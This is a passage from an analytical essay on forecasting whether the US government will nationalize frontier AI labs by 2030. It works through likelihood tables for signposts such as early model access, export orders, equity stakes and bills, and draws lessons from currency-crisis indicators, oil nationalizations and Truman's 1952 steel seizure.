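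An order for early access could come before government control, partnership or arm's-length relations. Early access is useful to a government that will later take control, and it is one of the three conditions for partnership in the resolution text. It is less common in futures where the relationship later fades. The order is therefore decent evidence against arm's-length relations, but almost no evidence for control over partnership or the reverse.

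The refusal to license models deserves its own entry. Officials had a chance to claim the final say over releases and declined it, which is more likely in futures where the labs keep that say. This is only modest evidence for those futures, because an administration can change its mind and an informal expectation can partly substitute for a license.

That same month, the Commerce Department's export order led Anthropic to disable its Mythos 5 model and Fable 5, a public version it had just released. Anthropic said that officials believed they knew of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, but had not given specifics. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly alerted the government. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify the restriction. The Cairo Review argues that labs, cloud providers and several agencies improvised the decision, and that confusion about who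 had authority is likely to lead to more formal government review.

A forecaster might expect such an order in 60 percent of the nationalization futures, 30 percent of the partnership futures and 10 percent of the arm's-length ones. This is the most informative of the four developments, because officials overruled a lab about a product already on sale. It still isn't proof of nationalization, because export controls apply to many industries, the restriction was temporary, and a government partner with the power to stop a lab in an emergency would use it in this kind of case. The forecaster should move further toward nationalization if officials begin to use such orders routinely, or use one to decide what a lab trains next.

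### Public shares in AI labs

Sanders proposed a 50 percent government stake in June, and Trump also made a proposal that month. OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5 percent stake. These statements are evidence of different things, though traders treated them as one big piece of news.

Politicians might talk about public shares whatever the eventual outcome, because such talk carries little political risk and appeals to voters who dislike the industry. A completed purchase is more informative, but it could still be part of a broader industrial policy rather than an attempt to control AI. The administration had already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. An offer of shares from the lab is even harder to interpret. OpenAI might want a shareholder with influence over permits and contracts, or might hope that offering 5 percent would weaken a demand for 50 percent.

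Suppose the government buys a 5 percent stake in a lab in half of the futures that end in nationalization, 40 percent of those that end in partnership and 20 percent of those that end in arm's-length relations. If the three outcomes start at 10, 60 and 30 percent, the purchase would move them to about 14, 69 and 17 percent. Most of the gain goes to partnership, even though a headline about public ownership would suggest nationalization.

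### A table of likelihoods

The starting probabilities in the running example already reflect the events of 2026, so those events should not be counted again. The table therefore gives the chance, under each 2030 end state, that a similar development involving the leading lab occurs in 2027 or 2028. It also includes the committee vote from the earlier example and an order about training. All the numbers are illustrative.

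| Development | Nationalization | Partnership | Arm's-length relations | Nationalization ÷ partnership | Partnership ÷ arm's-length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials threaten the lab with the Defense Production Act | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 1 |
| The government bars the lab from defense contracts | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The lab shows officials its new models before release | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
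| An order makes the lab withdraw a released model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2 | 3 |
| The government acquires 5 percent of the lab | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 2 |
| A committee approves a bill to let an agency block releases | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3 | 1 |
| Officials order the lab to change a training run | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 8 | 5 |

Early access, a small stake and exclusion from contracts mainly help to distinguish partnership from arm's-length relations. The committee vote only distinguishes nationalization from the other outcomes. A forced withdrawal and an order about training distinguish each outcome from every other. Nothing publicly known from 2026 gave officials a say over training, which is largely why it remained so unclear, after such an eventful year, whether to expect partnership or nationalization.

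The small ratios should be treated with caution, because few people can say with confidence that a 5 percent stake is likelier under nationalization than under partnership. Lowering the probability under nationalization from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the ratio from 1.25 to 1, and raising it to 0.6 increases the ratio to 1.5. A forecaster who finds all three probabilities equally plausible should probably treat the purchase as uninformative about which of the two outcomes is likelier. The same adjustment would hardly change the weight given to the order about training.

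The table also shows how Heuer's counting rule can mislead. If a forecaster marks every likelihood below 0.35 as inconsistent and looks only at the first five rows, which cover the kinds of development seen or discussed in 2026, nationalization gets one mark against it, partnership two and arm's-length relations four. The rule would then rank nationalization first, even though partnership started out six times as probable. Heuer warned that the count gives only a rough ranking and that the analyst must make the final judgment, but a forecaster who has to correct the count by hand may as well use the probabilities. Multiplying the likelihoods from several rows requires some care, because the developments may overlap.

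### Does partial control lead to a takeover?

Behind each figure in the nationalization column is an assumption about how takeovers come about. On one view, partial control is a stepping stone. The argument runs like this:

1. Officials already have some influence over the labs, through contracts and early access to models.
2. Partial influence will leave them dissatisfied, so they will ask for more.
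3. Each measure makes the next one easier, because it gives the government information, staff inside the lab and a precedent.
4. No court, legislature, rival supplier or practical cost will stop them before they have the final say.
5. All this will happen by the forecast date.

The scenario by jhallard gives the best account of why officials might stay dissatisfied. The government first wins the right to use an existing model on its own terms, but within three months that model has fallen behind the newest ones. The government then seeks the lab's newest model and finds that the lab has trained it to refuse some military requests. Officials who first complained about contract terms now want a say in training. The dispute also leaves the lab short of money, and the government guarantees its debts in return for board seats, which opens a route to control that nobody planned.

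An argument can be more likely to fail than to hold even when each of its premises is likely. The first premise here is plainly true. If each of the other four has an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the whole argument has about a 41 percent chance (0.8 to the fourth power). At 70 percent each, the chance is 24 percent.

The premise that nothing will stop the escalation is the most doubtful. In the Anthropic dispute, the department was refused and went to other suppliers, and a judge struck down part of its punishment. jhallard assumes that a government that is determined enough will find a way around the law. That may be true, but in the same scenario coercion drives out researchers and customers until the government controls a lab that is no longer at the frontier. Officials who foresaw that would have a strong reason to stop early.

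The opposing view is that partial control substitutes for a takeover. Officials want the best models on classified networks, protection against theft and a way to delay a dangerous release, among other things. If contracts, testing and an occasional order provide these, ownership adds little. It would also bring disputes over compensation, liability and the constitution, which, according to The Cairo Review, could not be resolved quickly. Each success for partial control would then make a takeover less attractive.

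This argument assumes that officials' demands will stay roughly fixed while the technology changes, which is a strong assumption. An arrangement that satisfies the Pentagon today might look reckless once a model can do most of the work of designing its successor. The argument also assumes that partial control works. The theft of a model or a serious attack could convince a president that voluntary arrangements had failed.

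On either view, some partial control would come before almost any takeover, so its presence alone cannot show which view is right. To tell the views apart, forecasters need to compare how often takeovers follow partial control that worked with how often they follow partial control that failed.

### How the choice changes the sign of the evidence

Forecasters can draw opposite conclusions from the 5 percent stake, depending on whether they see it as a stepping stone to nationalization or a substitute for it. Someone who holds the stepping-stone view might expect the purchase in 80 percent of the futures that end in nationalization, and someone who holds the substitute view in 20 percent. Suppose both expect it in 40 percent of the futures that end in partnership and 20 percent of those that end in arm's-length relations, and both start with a 10 percent probability of nationalization. After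 the purchase, the first forecaster's probability of nationalization rises to 21 percent and the second's falls to 6 percent.

The 0.5 in the table is the average of 0.8 and 0.2, which suits a forecaster who thinks the two mechanisms are equally common among futures that end in nationalization. Its ratio of 1.25 therefore combines two strong, opposing views that nearly cancel out, and a forecaster who became convinced of either view should replace it.

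Several other signposts change direction in the same way. The table shows what each would do to the probability of nationalization relative to partnership.

| Development | If partial control is a stepping stone | If partial control is a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Labs give the government early access to models | Up | Down |
| The government buys a small stake | Up | Down |
| A committee approves a bill to block releases | Up | Down |
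| A court limits the government's power over releases | Down | Up |
| A lab pulls out of voluntary testing | Down | Up |
| Officials order a lab to change a training run | Up | Up |

The committee vote in the running example could raise or lower the probability of nationalization. Its likelihood ratio of 3 is based on the assumption that a power over releases tends to grow into a power over training. But officials who can already block a release may have less reason to take over the lab. On this substitute view, the bill might advance in only 10 percent of the futures that end in nationalization and 20 percent of the others. The vote would then lower the probability of nationalization from 10 percent to about 5 percent, instead of raising it to 25 percent as in the earlier calculation. A forecaster who uses the ratio of 3 should write down the stepping-stone assumption next to it.

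How officials act after getting what they asked for can also help show whether partial control is a stepping stone to nationalization or a substitute for it. If it is a stepping stone, officials should soon follow each concession with new demands that reach further into the lab's work. If it is a substitute, their demands should level off while the arrangement works and grow mainly after it fails.

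The record so far partly supports each view. The June order gave officials a voluntary way to get early access to models. That same month they forced a model off the market, and by July they were choosing which companies could use new ones. But in September they settled for another voluntary accord.

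## Leading and lagging indicators

An order to change a training run distinguishes nationalization from partnership better than any other development in the table of likelihoods. But it would probably come late, when officials already had much of the control that the forecast is meant to predict.

A leading indicator is a signpost that tends to appear well before the outcome. A lagging indicator appears with the outcome or after it, and mainly confirms it. Signposts with a longer lead time, the time between the signpost and the outcome, tend to be less reliable because an early event can usually lead to several different outcomes.

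Signposts range from early and weak, like a speech, to late and strong, like a statute. In the running example, a senator might call for a takeover of the leading lab in 95 percent of the futures that end in nationalization and in 80 percent of the others. The speech could come four years before nationalization, but its likelihood ratio is only about 1.2, so it raises the probability from 10 percent to about 12 percent. A president might sign a takeover law in 50 percent of the nationalization futures and in 0.1 percent of the others, because a court could block the law or Congress could repeal it before the takeover. The likelihood ratio is 500, which raises the probability from 10 percent to 98 percent, but the signing gives no advance warning.

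How much lead time is enough depends on who needs the forecast. Six months may be plenty for an investor who can sell shares in a day, but it is useless to a safety researcher choosing a two-year project.

### The signals approach to currency crises

Economists have measured this trade-off for currency crises, in which a country's currency falls sharply or its central bank loses much of its foreign reserves. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, proposed the best-known method, the signals approach. It uses monthly figures such as exports, share prices and the real exchange rate, which is the value of a currency after adjusting for prices at home and abroad. Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, explain how it works:

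1. Define a crisis. The index combines the currency's monthly fall with the monthly loss of reserves, and a crisis is a month in which the index exceeds its average by more than three standard deviations.
2. Set a warning window. A signal counts as correct if a crisis follows within 24 months.
3. Set a threshold for each indicator, as a percentile of the country's own history. For example, a month might count as a signal if credit growth is among the highest 20 percent of that country's readings.
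4. Sort every month into one of four boxes.

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| **Signal** | A: correct signal | B: false signal |
| **No signal** | C: missed crisis | D: correct silence |

5. Choose the threshold with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio:

noise-to-signal ratio = [B ÷ (B + D)] ÷ [A ÷ (A + C)]

The noise-to-signal ratio is the share of calm months with a signal divided by the share of pre-crisis months with one. In 120 months of data, for example, 20 might fall in the two years before a crisis. If an indicator crosses its threshold in 10 of those 20 months and in 10 of the 100 calm ones, the ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.5, or 0.2. This is the inverse of the likelihood ratio, so a signal is five times as probable before a crisis as in calm times. The chance that a month precedes a crisis is 17 percent for a month picked at random and 50 percent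 for a month with a signal.

With a stricter threshold, the indicator might cross it in only 4 of the pre-crisis months and 1 of the calm months. The ratio improves to 0.05 and 80 percent of the signals are correct, but the indicator misses 16 of the 20 pre-crisis months. A forecaster who considers only the ratio can end up with an indicator that gives few false alarms because it rarely signals.

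Berg and Pattillo, two economists at the International Monetary Fund, tested how well the method would have worked just before the Asian crisis of 1997. They set the thresholds using data from 23 countries up to April 1995. Only eight of the 15 original indicators were informative. The real exchange rate was the best, with a ratio of 0.25. Falling share prices had a ratio of 1.59, which means they were more common in calm months than before crises.

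They then combined the indicators into a single probability of crisis, giving more weight to those with lower ratios, and tested it on later months. Of 460 monthly observations, 122 came before a crisis.

| Warning issued when the estimated probability exceeds | Warnings | Correct warnings | Share of pre-crisis months caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 83 | 31 | 25% |
| 50% | 6 | 5 | 4% |

At the lower cutoff, a crisis followed 37 percent of the months with a warning and 24 percent of those without. The warnings were therefore better than guesswork, but their likelihood ratio was only about 1.7, and three quarters of the pre-crisis months had no warning. The higher cutoff looks much more reliable, but it produced only six warnings, which is too few to rely on.

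Other researchers disagreed about how encouraging these results were. Kaminsky (2000), in *Currency and Banking Crises*, found clear signs of distress in the Asian economies up to 18 months before their currencies collapsed, but accepted that the exact timing of crises would probably remain impossible to predict. Edison (2000), in the Federal Reserve study *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, found that the model often missed crises or predicted ones that never happened. Edison recommended it for the more modest job of picking out countries for closer study.

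Rare events are even harder to forecast. Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000), in *Early Warning System*, applied the approach to 87 currency crises and 29 banking crises. Share prices had a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.46 for both, but after a signal the chance of a currency crisis was 48 percent and the chance of a banking crisis only 23 percent, because banking crises were less common. If a takeover followed only 1 percent of months, a signal with the same ratio would raise the probability to about 2 percent.

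### Why forecasters cannot calibrate AI signposts this way

Kaminsky had data on 76 currency crises in 20 countries. The US government has never taken over a frontier AI lab, so boxes A and C are both empty, and the bottom half of the noise-to-signal ratio is zero divided by zero. Forecasters can still fill in B and D, since they can count the threats and bills that no takeover has followed so far. That would give them the top half of the ratio, which is how often a signpost appears when no takeover follows.

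Official hostility to AI labs is also harder to measure than exports, which are reported every month in comparable units. There is no monthly index of hostility, and two people could easily disagree about whether a cabinet member's remark was a threat. Berg and Pattillo warned that researchers who search through many indicators can find some that fit a few past crises by luck. AI lab nationalization has no past cases, so an analyst can make almost any indicator look plausible.

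People may also react to the warnings. Berg and Pattillo noted that a government might see a signal and act in time to avoid a crisis, and that investors might focus on one indicator and cause a crisis. A lab that saw a takeover coming could offer the government more access to its models, which might prevent the takeover. The signpost would then be counted as a false signal even though the danger was real.

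Forecasters can at least give each signpost a threshold and a time window so that it can be scored. "Officials threaten the lab" is too vague, but forecasters could test "A cabinet member publicly threatens to use a named legal power against the lab, and nationalization follows within 24 months" and record over several years how often it was wrong. Until they have that record, they have to base likelihood ratios on judgment and on other industries.

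### What came before oil nationalizations

Governments have nationalized oil companies often enough for the pattern to be studied statistically. In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) found that from 1960 to 2006, governments were more likely to nationalize when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. In a summary of an earlier version, written for the economics site VoxEU, they counted 73 nationalizations between 1960 and 2002. Most took place in the 1970s, when prices were at record levels, and nationalizations almost stopped when prices fell in the 1980s and 1990s.

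Guriev and colleagues argue that high prices lead to takeovers because nobody can hold a government to a deal in which it raises taxes when prices rise and leaves the more efficient private company in charge. The government is both a party to that contract and its enforcer. The company is protected by the government's interest in future revenue, and by courts and legislatures that make officials consider the long term. When the price is high enough, the immediate gain from a takeover outweighs the future revenue. Institutions also mattered within single countries, where takeovers were more likely in periods when checks on the government had weakened.

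*Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?* (Mahdavi, 2014) provides effect sizes from data on 62 oil-producing countries between 1945 and 2005. It defines a nationalization as a state setting up an oil company in which it owns the majority. The probabilities are for one country in one year.

| Predictor | Change | Modeled probability |
|---|---|---|
| Oil price | From average to three standard deviations above it | About 1% to 4% |
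| Political system | From full autocracy to full democracy | About 3% to under 1% |
| Membership of OPEC, the oil exporters' group | From non-member to member | About 1% to just under 5% |

Takeovers were also more likely when other countries had carried them out in the previous year, an association that mostly faded within two years. Mahdavi used OPEC membership as a rough stand-in for the belief that foreign companies were taking an unfair share of the profits. These are correlations, and Mahdavi does not claim they establish causes.

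The effects look small because they are annual. A 4 percent annual risk adds up to about 18 percent over five years, compared with about 5 percent for a 1 percent annual risk. Even so, the model rarely predicted a takeover outright. Bolivia's modeled probability rose 24-fold, from 0.2 percent in 2005 to 4.8 percent in 2006, the year it nationalized, but a forecaster using the model would still have bet against nationalization.

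The data also include the United States, whose modeled probability of nationalization peaked at 10 percent in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo. No nationalization followed. Mahdavi treats this as one of the model's weak predictions, which seems harsh, because an event with a 10 percent probability should fail to happen nine times out of ten.

Mahdavi also compares Iran and Saudi Arabia in detail. Between 1943 and 1951, the Iranian government received 27 percent of the revenue from its oil, while the Saudi government received 62 percent. Britain refused to split profits equally with Iran, which nationalized its oil industry in 1951. The American companies in Saudi Arabia agreed to an equal split in 1950, and the Saudi government did not begin its takeover until 1974. A comparison of two countries is weak evidence, but it fits the view that partial concessions can substitute for a takeover,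 at least for a couple of decades.

### Which oil predictors carry over to AI

A lab's revenue is an imperfect equivalent to a high oil price. Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic's was approaching $47 billion a year in May 2026, a 47-fold increase since early 2025. But oil stays in the ground after a takeover, whereas much of a lab's value lies in its models and in researchers who can resign. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) says that a frontier model depreciates within months. In Guriev and colleagues' terms, the immediate prize is small and future cooperation is worth a lot, so a government has less reason to take over a lab.

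That would change if officials believed that one model would give its owner a lasting military or economic advantage, because nationalization would then bring an enormous immediate gain. A sudden jump in capability therefore resembles an oil price shock more closely than revenue does.

The link between weak institutions and nationalization applies only partly to American AI labs. Courts and elections lower the starting probability of a takeover, but because they are present every year, they don't help predict when one might happen. A change in these institutions could, so a broad grant of emergency power by Congress or a run of court rulings deferring to the president on national security would count as a leading indicator.

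The spread of oil nationalizations from one country to another is a poor guide to what will happen with AI labs. Mahdavi argues that the first countries to nationalize reduce the risk of foreign retaliation for the rest, but Washington would have little retaliation to fear for taking over an American company. A Chinese takeover of a Chinese lab might still push American officials to act, out of fear of falling behind, but the oil data are not evidence for that.

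Resentment over who gets the profits is already part of the AI debate. Senator Bernie Sanders argued for public shares, saying AI's wealth should benefit everyone. In the oil cases, the companies were mostly foreign, which made the resentment stronger. Because this resentment is about money, higher taxes or a public stake could address it without giving officials any say over training.

The oil studies are best used to judge the direction of an effect. There is no good reason to apply their effect sizes to AI labs.

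### AI signposts by stage

AI signposts fall roughly into seven stages. The lead times and likelihood ratios below are illustrative, and the ratios compare nationalization with partnership.

| Stage | Example | Possible lead time | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability shock | A lab withholds a model that could help to design biological weapons | 1 to 5 years | 1.5 |
| Public statements | A senator calls for a takeover | 1 to 4 years | 1.2 |
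| Draft bills | A senator introduces a takeover bill | 1 to 3 years | 1.3 |
| Budgets and staff | Congress funds a federal team able to train frontier models | 1 to 2 years | 4 |
| Legal authority | A new law lets an agency block releases | 6 months to 2 years | 5 |
| Use of authority | Officials order the lab to change a training run | Up to 1 year | 8 |
| Change of control | The Treasury acquires half the lab's voting rights | None | Over 100 |

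The indicators in the middle rows are the most useful. A government has to hire people and find money before it can run a lab well, and it may start a year or more ahead. Bills and speeches take little effort, and by the last stage nationalization has already happened.

Events need not follow this order. The export order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 relied on powers the government already had, so officials could act on a worrying capability without a new law. The Defense Production Act is also already law. In a crisis the middle stages could take days, and a forecaster waiting for a bill would get no warning. An indicator's lead time also has to fit the forecast's deadline. A bill introduced in October 2030 has almost no chance of producing a takeover by 31 December, whatever its contents.

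The Cairo Review names four triggers that could push Washington towards tighter control:

- **A capability threshold:** a model can do something widely seen as dangerous, such as finding unknown software flaws or carrying out long research projects alone, especially if the lab itself considers general release unsafe.
- **Loss of visibility:** officials learn too late about a major training run or a jump in capability, or cannot evaluate it independently.
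- **Military dependence:** frontier models become central to work such as cyber operations or targeting, and the government demands guaranteed access and the right to override the lab.
- **Geopolitical shock:** a Chinese breakthrough, for example, or evidence that a rival has combined frontier models with its military in a way that threatens the American lead.

All four can come early, but they could also lead to a closer partnership, which The Cairo Review considers more likely. Their likelihood ratios should therefore be modest. They also differ in how easy they are for outsiders to notice. Labs often announce new capabilities, but officials who have lost track of a training run would rarely say so. Military dependence grows gradually, with no clear date, so a forecaster would need to pick a measurable sign, such as a defense system that works with only one lab's model.

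Security researcher Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders add a financial route to this list. They propose that if investors abandon OpenAI and Anthropic, the government should turn the companies' research into public laboratories and run their computing like a utility. Nationalization would then be a rescue of failing companies, so forecasters who watch only for dangerous capabilities and rivalry with China could miss it.

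Signposts in the budgets and staff stage need careful wording. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended resident auditors inside AI companies, a federal AI emergency unit and written triggers for emergency plans. A government might fund all of these and still want only a well-informed partnership. Hiring engineers who can train a frontier model would be stronger evidence of nationalization, because a government that meant to leave training to the labs would have less use for them.

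### Cheap talk and costly commitment

In game theory, cheap talk is communication that does not bind the speaker or require them to give anything up. A costly commitment is an action that someone who did not mean to follow through would lose a lot by taking or undoing.

Expense alone doesn't make an action a strong indicator, because a government might spend billions of dollars on AI chips under any of the three end states. The expense has to be a heavier burden on those who don't intend a takeover. If Congress would fund a federal training team in 40 percent of the futures with nationalization and 10 percent of those without it, a decision to fund one raises the probability of nationalization from 10 percent to 31 percent, whereas the senator's speech raised it to 12 percent.

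Several widely quoted statements from 2026 were cheap talk in this sense. Alex Karp of Palantir told fellow executives that the momentum was with people who wanted to nationalize the labs. According to Lichtenberg, Karp was also urging them to stop angering the public by attributing layoffs to AI. His claim about momentum supported that argument whether or not he knew of any official plan, so it is weak evidence that one existed.

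David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned on 5 June that nationalization would speed up a merger of corporate and government power. Hours later, Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies. Even a prominent former adviser's objections were a poor guide to what the president would say that same day.

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argued against both outright government ownership and equity stakes, and for relying on broad taxes and general regulation instead. Thierer has long defended markets in technology policy and would probably have written much the same in any of the three futures, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The ratio is also close to 1 for Schneier and Sanders's essay, but their proposal has a condition that forecasters can watch. A failed share offering,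 or a lab's request for an emergency federal loan, would be much better evidence than the essay.

None of these people could order a takeover or prevent one. Trump's remark deserves more attention because he could act on it and his administration had done similar things before. Lichtenberg cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the administration already held stakes in roughly 20 private companies. That record makes it more plausible that the government would buy shares in an AI lab, but it is weak evidence about whether officials want to control training.

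Talk is more informative when it goes against the speaker's interests or known views. If Thierer endorsed public ownership, or the head of a leading lab asked the government to take over the lab, a forecaster would have good reason to ask what had changed. A president who publicly set a date for a takeover would risk some embarrassment if it didn't happen, so that statement would also be a little more informative.

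A bill can also mention nationalization without committing the government to anything. The Cairo Review reports that a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It reads the phrase as an early sign of contingency planning, not an immediate plan. That seems reasonable, but how much the phrase matters depends on the clause around it. A clause telling an agency to study nationalization as one option would give nobody the power to carry it out, while a clause authorizing the president to take over a lab would create that power as soon as the bill became law.

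Forecasters should record what a bill would make officials do, and who is sponsoring it, before they react to a striking phrase in it. A senator can draft a bill with little effort or political risk. Sponsors from both parties, a committee vote or funding for the agency would each show that someone was willing to use their influence to advance it. Even a bill that only ordered a study could be useful to forecasters, since the study would have a due date and its recommendations would be a new signpost.

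### Signposts that officials can keep secret

Budgets and staff are good leading indicators only if people outside government can see them, and national security officials can classify both. The less likely the public would be to learn of a change in either, the less a forecaster should infer from a lack of reports.

Suppose that in 50 percent of the futures that end in nationalization, and in 5 percent of the others, the government has a classified program by the end of 2028 to prepare for taking over the leading lab. The forecaster starts, as before, with a 10 percent probability of nationalization and has heard nothing about such a program.

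| Chance that an existing program becomes public | Silence if nationalization is coming | Silence otherwise | Probability of nationalization after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55% | 95.5% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 75% | 97.5% | 7.9% |
| 10% | 95% | 99.5% | 9.6% |

In the first row, the program would stay out of the news in 55 percent of the nationalization futures: 50 percent in which it doesn't exist and 5 percent in which it exists but stays hidden. The lack of news is therefore fairly good evidence that no takeover is coming. In the last row, the forecaster would probably have heard nothing either way, so the lack of news hardly changes the probability.

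A second year of silence is weaker evidence against a secret program than the first. If officials have kept one hidden through 2028, they can probably keep it hidden through 2029, so applying the same likelihood ratio each year would wrongly push the probability towards zero.

Some traces of a secret program are hard to hide, such as senior researchers leaving a lab for unexplained government jobs, or construction at a national laboratory. In 2026 the Commerce Department published a page announcing that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined its voluntary model testing, but took it down soon afterwards, according to The Cairo Review. A forecaster who saved the page would have had evidence that one who checked a week later missed. If watching for such traces raised the chance of noticing a program from 10 to 50 percent, finding none would again be moderately useful evidence that no program exists.

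A confirmed leak would be strong evidence even if leaks are rare. The takeover program is ten times as common in the nationalization futures, so if it is equally likely to leak in all futures, proof that it exists has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the probability of nationalization to 53 percent. An unconfirmed report is weaker evidence, because when real programs seldom leak, a larger share of reports are false. If a real program has only a 10 percent chance of becoming public, and a false report would appear in 2 percent of the futures without a true report, the likelihood ratio of a report drops to about 2.8 and the probability rises only to about 24 percent.

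## How often past alarms ended in a takeover

Every calculation in the running example has so far assumed a 10 percent starting probability of nationalization. Forecasters can roughly check that figure by looking at what happened after the many occasions when American officials threatened or proposed a takeover.

A serious official threat, proposal or legal step towards a takeover is a false alarm if no takeover follows within a stated time. Four years is a sensible limit here because the running example has about four years left.

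### Two measures of false alarms

The claim that takeover alarms are usually false could mean that most alarms are not followed by a takeover, or that alarms are common when no takeover is coming. Weather forecasters measure the first with the false-alarm ratio, which is the share of alarms that no event followed. They measure the second with the false-alarm rate, which is the share of periods without an event that still had an alarm.

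The two can differ enormously. The table shows two invented industries and counts each company once for every year it existed.

| | Quiet industry | Noisy industry |
|---|---|---|
| Company-years shortly before a takeover | 10 | 60 |
| Of these, with an alarm | 8 | 54 |
| Other company-years | 1,000 | 40 |
| Of these, with an alarm | 40 | 36 |
| **False-alarm ratio** | 40 of 48, or 83% | 36 of 90, or 40% |
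| **False-alarm rate** | 40 of 1,000, or 4% | 36 of 40, or 90% |
| Likelihood ratio of an alarm | 20 | 1 |
| Probability of a takeover before and after an alarm | 1%, then 17% | 60%, then 60% |

In the quiet industry, five out of six alarms are false, but an alarm still multiplies the odds of a takeover by 20. In the noisy industry, a takeover follows most alarms, but officials make threats almost all the time, so one more threat doesn't change the odds.

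A list of past alarms can provide only the false-alarm ratio, which is the share of alarms that no takeover followed. The false-alarm rate is the share of years without a takeover that had an alarm, so it also requires a count of the years with neither. A forecaster needs the ratio to set a starting probability after an alarm. The rate, together with the share of takeovers that an alarm preceded, shows how far the next alarm should move the forecast. For AI labs, the rate may now be high. Officials made so many threats and proposals in 2026 that another one in 2027 would be weak evidence of a coming takeover, even if it were alarming in itself.

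### Who built 35 American innovations

The 2025 workshop on government-led AI projects used a different kind of base rate. According to *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, the organizers gathered 35 technologies developed in the United States, excluding those with foreign or international origins, such as the steam engine. They sorted the technologies into five reference classes, each sharing a feature with advanced AI, and calculated how often the government had led the project.

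| Reference class | Why it might resemble advanced AI | Government-led |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Many industries will use it | 40% |
| Ambitious science and engineering goals | It is hard to build and the payoff is uncertain | 63% |
| Dual-use technologies | It has both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| Megaprojects costing over 0.1% of GDP | It may need vast sums of money | 78% |
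| Historically significant AI models | Private labs have built most AI so far | 23% |

The plain average of these shares is 52 percent. The organizers instead gave participants a tool that used a linear regression to estimate how much each feature changes the chance of government leadership. Users could set the weight of each class. With equal weights, the tool estimated a 59 percent probability of a government-led project, with a 90 percent interval from 21 to 88 percent.

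The group's final average of 34 percent was still far below that. Of the participants who named the classes that had led them to raise their forecasts, three mentioned megaprojects, two mentioned dual-use technologies and one mentioned ambitious science, the three classes with the highest government shares. Nobody cited the record of past AI models, which is arguably the closest match and supports lower forecasts.

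The workshop defined nationalization as a project beginning in a private lab and ending in a government one. None of the 35 projects did this, and one participant gave that as a reason for a low forecast. It is some evidence, but weaker than it seems, because the data cover only who built each technology, and any project the government led from the start had no private builder to take over. If only 17 of the 35 had begun as private projects, the relevant record would be zero takeovers in 17 chances.

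The high government shares are just as easy to misread. The atomic bomb is a good precedent for a government that starts its own AI project or hires contractors to build one, but a poor precedent for a government that takes over a company already selling a product to millions of people. Forecasting that kind of takeover requires cases in which officials considered taking over a private business.

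### The steel seizure of 1952

President Harry Truman's seizure of the steel mills is the best-known American case, partly because it went wrong. Hanna describes how it came about in *A History of Nationalization in the United States 1917–2009*. The steelworkers' contracts were due to expire in December 1951, during the Korean War. The companies refused to raise wages unless the government let them raise prices. In March 1952, a federal wage board recommended terms that largely favored the union. The companies rejected them, and the union called a strike. On 8 April, Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to take over the mills.

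The companies sued at once. Government lawyers argued that a president could seize property in an emergency and that the courts had no power to review the seizure. A district judge rejected this argument, but an appeals court let the government keep the mills while the case continued. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three, and he returned the mills, which the government had held for 55 days. About 600,000 workers then went on strike for seven weeks before the companies agreed to roughly the wages the board had recommended.

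A forecaster in April 1952 would have had good reason to expect Truman's seizure of the steel mills to last. Truman had seized 28 other industrial properties in labor disputes between April 1945 and August 1946, according to the Independent Institute. He had also taken over 195 railroads in 1950. His friends and former allies made up most of the Supreme Court, and Korman writes in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that no one expected it to rule against him.

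The long record of successful seizures was a poor guide because Truman no longer had the statute that had supported many of them. Waxman and Weitzman (2020), in *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*, explain that a 1943 act had let the president seize plants needed for the war effort. Congress allowed it to expire and in 1947 passed a labor law that offered only a court order delaying a strike for up to 80 days. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that Congress had refused to authorize seizures to settle labor disputes.

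The ruling still left some room for future presidents. Hanna notes that only two of the six justices in the majority held that a seizure always needs authorization from Congress. The other four thought a president might act alone in some circumstances, though not in this case.

### Four takeovers that did not happen

During the oil crisis of the 1970s, Senator Adlai Stevenson III and other Democrats proposed a Federal Oil and Gas Corporation. It would have explored for oil and gas on public land, partly so that officials could compare its costs with those of private companies. Congress never created it. In 1975, 45 senators voted to break up the largest oil companies, too few to pass the measure, and in 1980 Congress taxed the companies' windfall profits instead. Mahdavi's model of oil nationalizations gave the United States its highest risk in these years, but the federal corporation, the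 proposal that got the most attention, would have competed with the oil companies without changing who owned them.

In early 2009, investors feared that the government would nationalize Citigroup and Bank of America, which had each received $45 billion in public money. Senator Christopher Dodd, who chaired the banking committee, said in February that a short period of nationalization might be necessary. The White House replied that it preferred privately owned banks. Regulators then tested whether 19 large banks could survive a deeper recession, and most of those that needed more capital found it without a takeover.

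Citigroup came closest to a takeover. The government acquired 36 percent of the bank, but it agreed to cast most of its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders, and Hanna reports that the government never nominated a director or asked for one to leave. A market question about a government stake would have resolved "Yes", but the bank would not have come close to counting as nationalized under the running example's resolution text.

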